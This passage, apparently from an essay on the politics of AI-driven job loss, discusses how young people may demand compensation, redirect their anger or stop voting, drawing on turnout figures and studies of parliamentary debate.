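Young people might instead accept the technology and ask for a share of the gains. That is more likely if most of them benefit from AI as consumers or workers, the losses fall on a minority, and the government can tax enough of the profits to help those who lose out. The British ChatGPT users fit this pattern, since they became more favorable to AI and moved left, but the exposed workers in Lall's study do not.

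Ordinary compensation also suits the parent better than the child. A benefit office can calculate what the welder lost from his old wage, but the business graduate usually can't claim unemployment insurance for a job he never had. Something like a hiring subsidy or a public job would help him more, but parliaments have hardly discussed such measures. Of the few mentions of compensation that Chueri and Törnberg found, 64% concerned income support and safety nets, and the rest concerned shorter working hours.

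Demand for compensation could grow quickly if AI began to displace established workers. Parents and children would then want help at the same time, and parents vote at higher rates than their children.

### Other targets, or not voting

If people can't tell why the work disappeared, or think nobody could have prevented it, they may turn their anger on immigrants or the governing party, or they may stop voting, as some Americans did where robots spread. These reactions are most likely where no party with a chance of power offers a remedy for automation, which Chueri and Törnberg's findings suggest is the case in much of Europe.

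Young Americans are already more likely to skip an election than to switch parties. In *Flow of young voters between 2024 and 2026* (Suzuki, 2026), 34% of registered voters under 30 who recalled voting for Trump in 2024 did not vote in 2026, while 11% voted for a Democratic House candidate. Among those who recalled voting for Kamala Harris, 19% did not vote in 2026. Many people skip every midterm, so these figures don't show that the nonvoters had given up on politics, let alone because of AI.

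All three outcomes could occur in the same generation. A graduate in an exposed field might want AI taxed, a nurse who likes working with it might want help for the workers it displaced, and a shop worker who had hoped for an office job might not vote at all. Politicians would hear least from the shop worker, and polls of likely voters would miss him too. Researchers who want to detect withdrawal early should therefore track turnout by field of study, starting with the degrees whose entry-level jobs are disappearing fastest.
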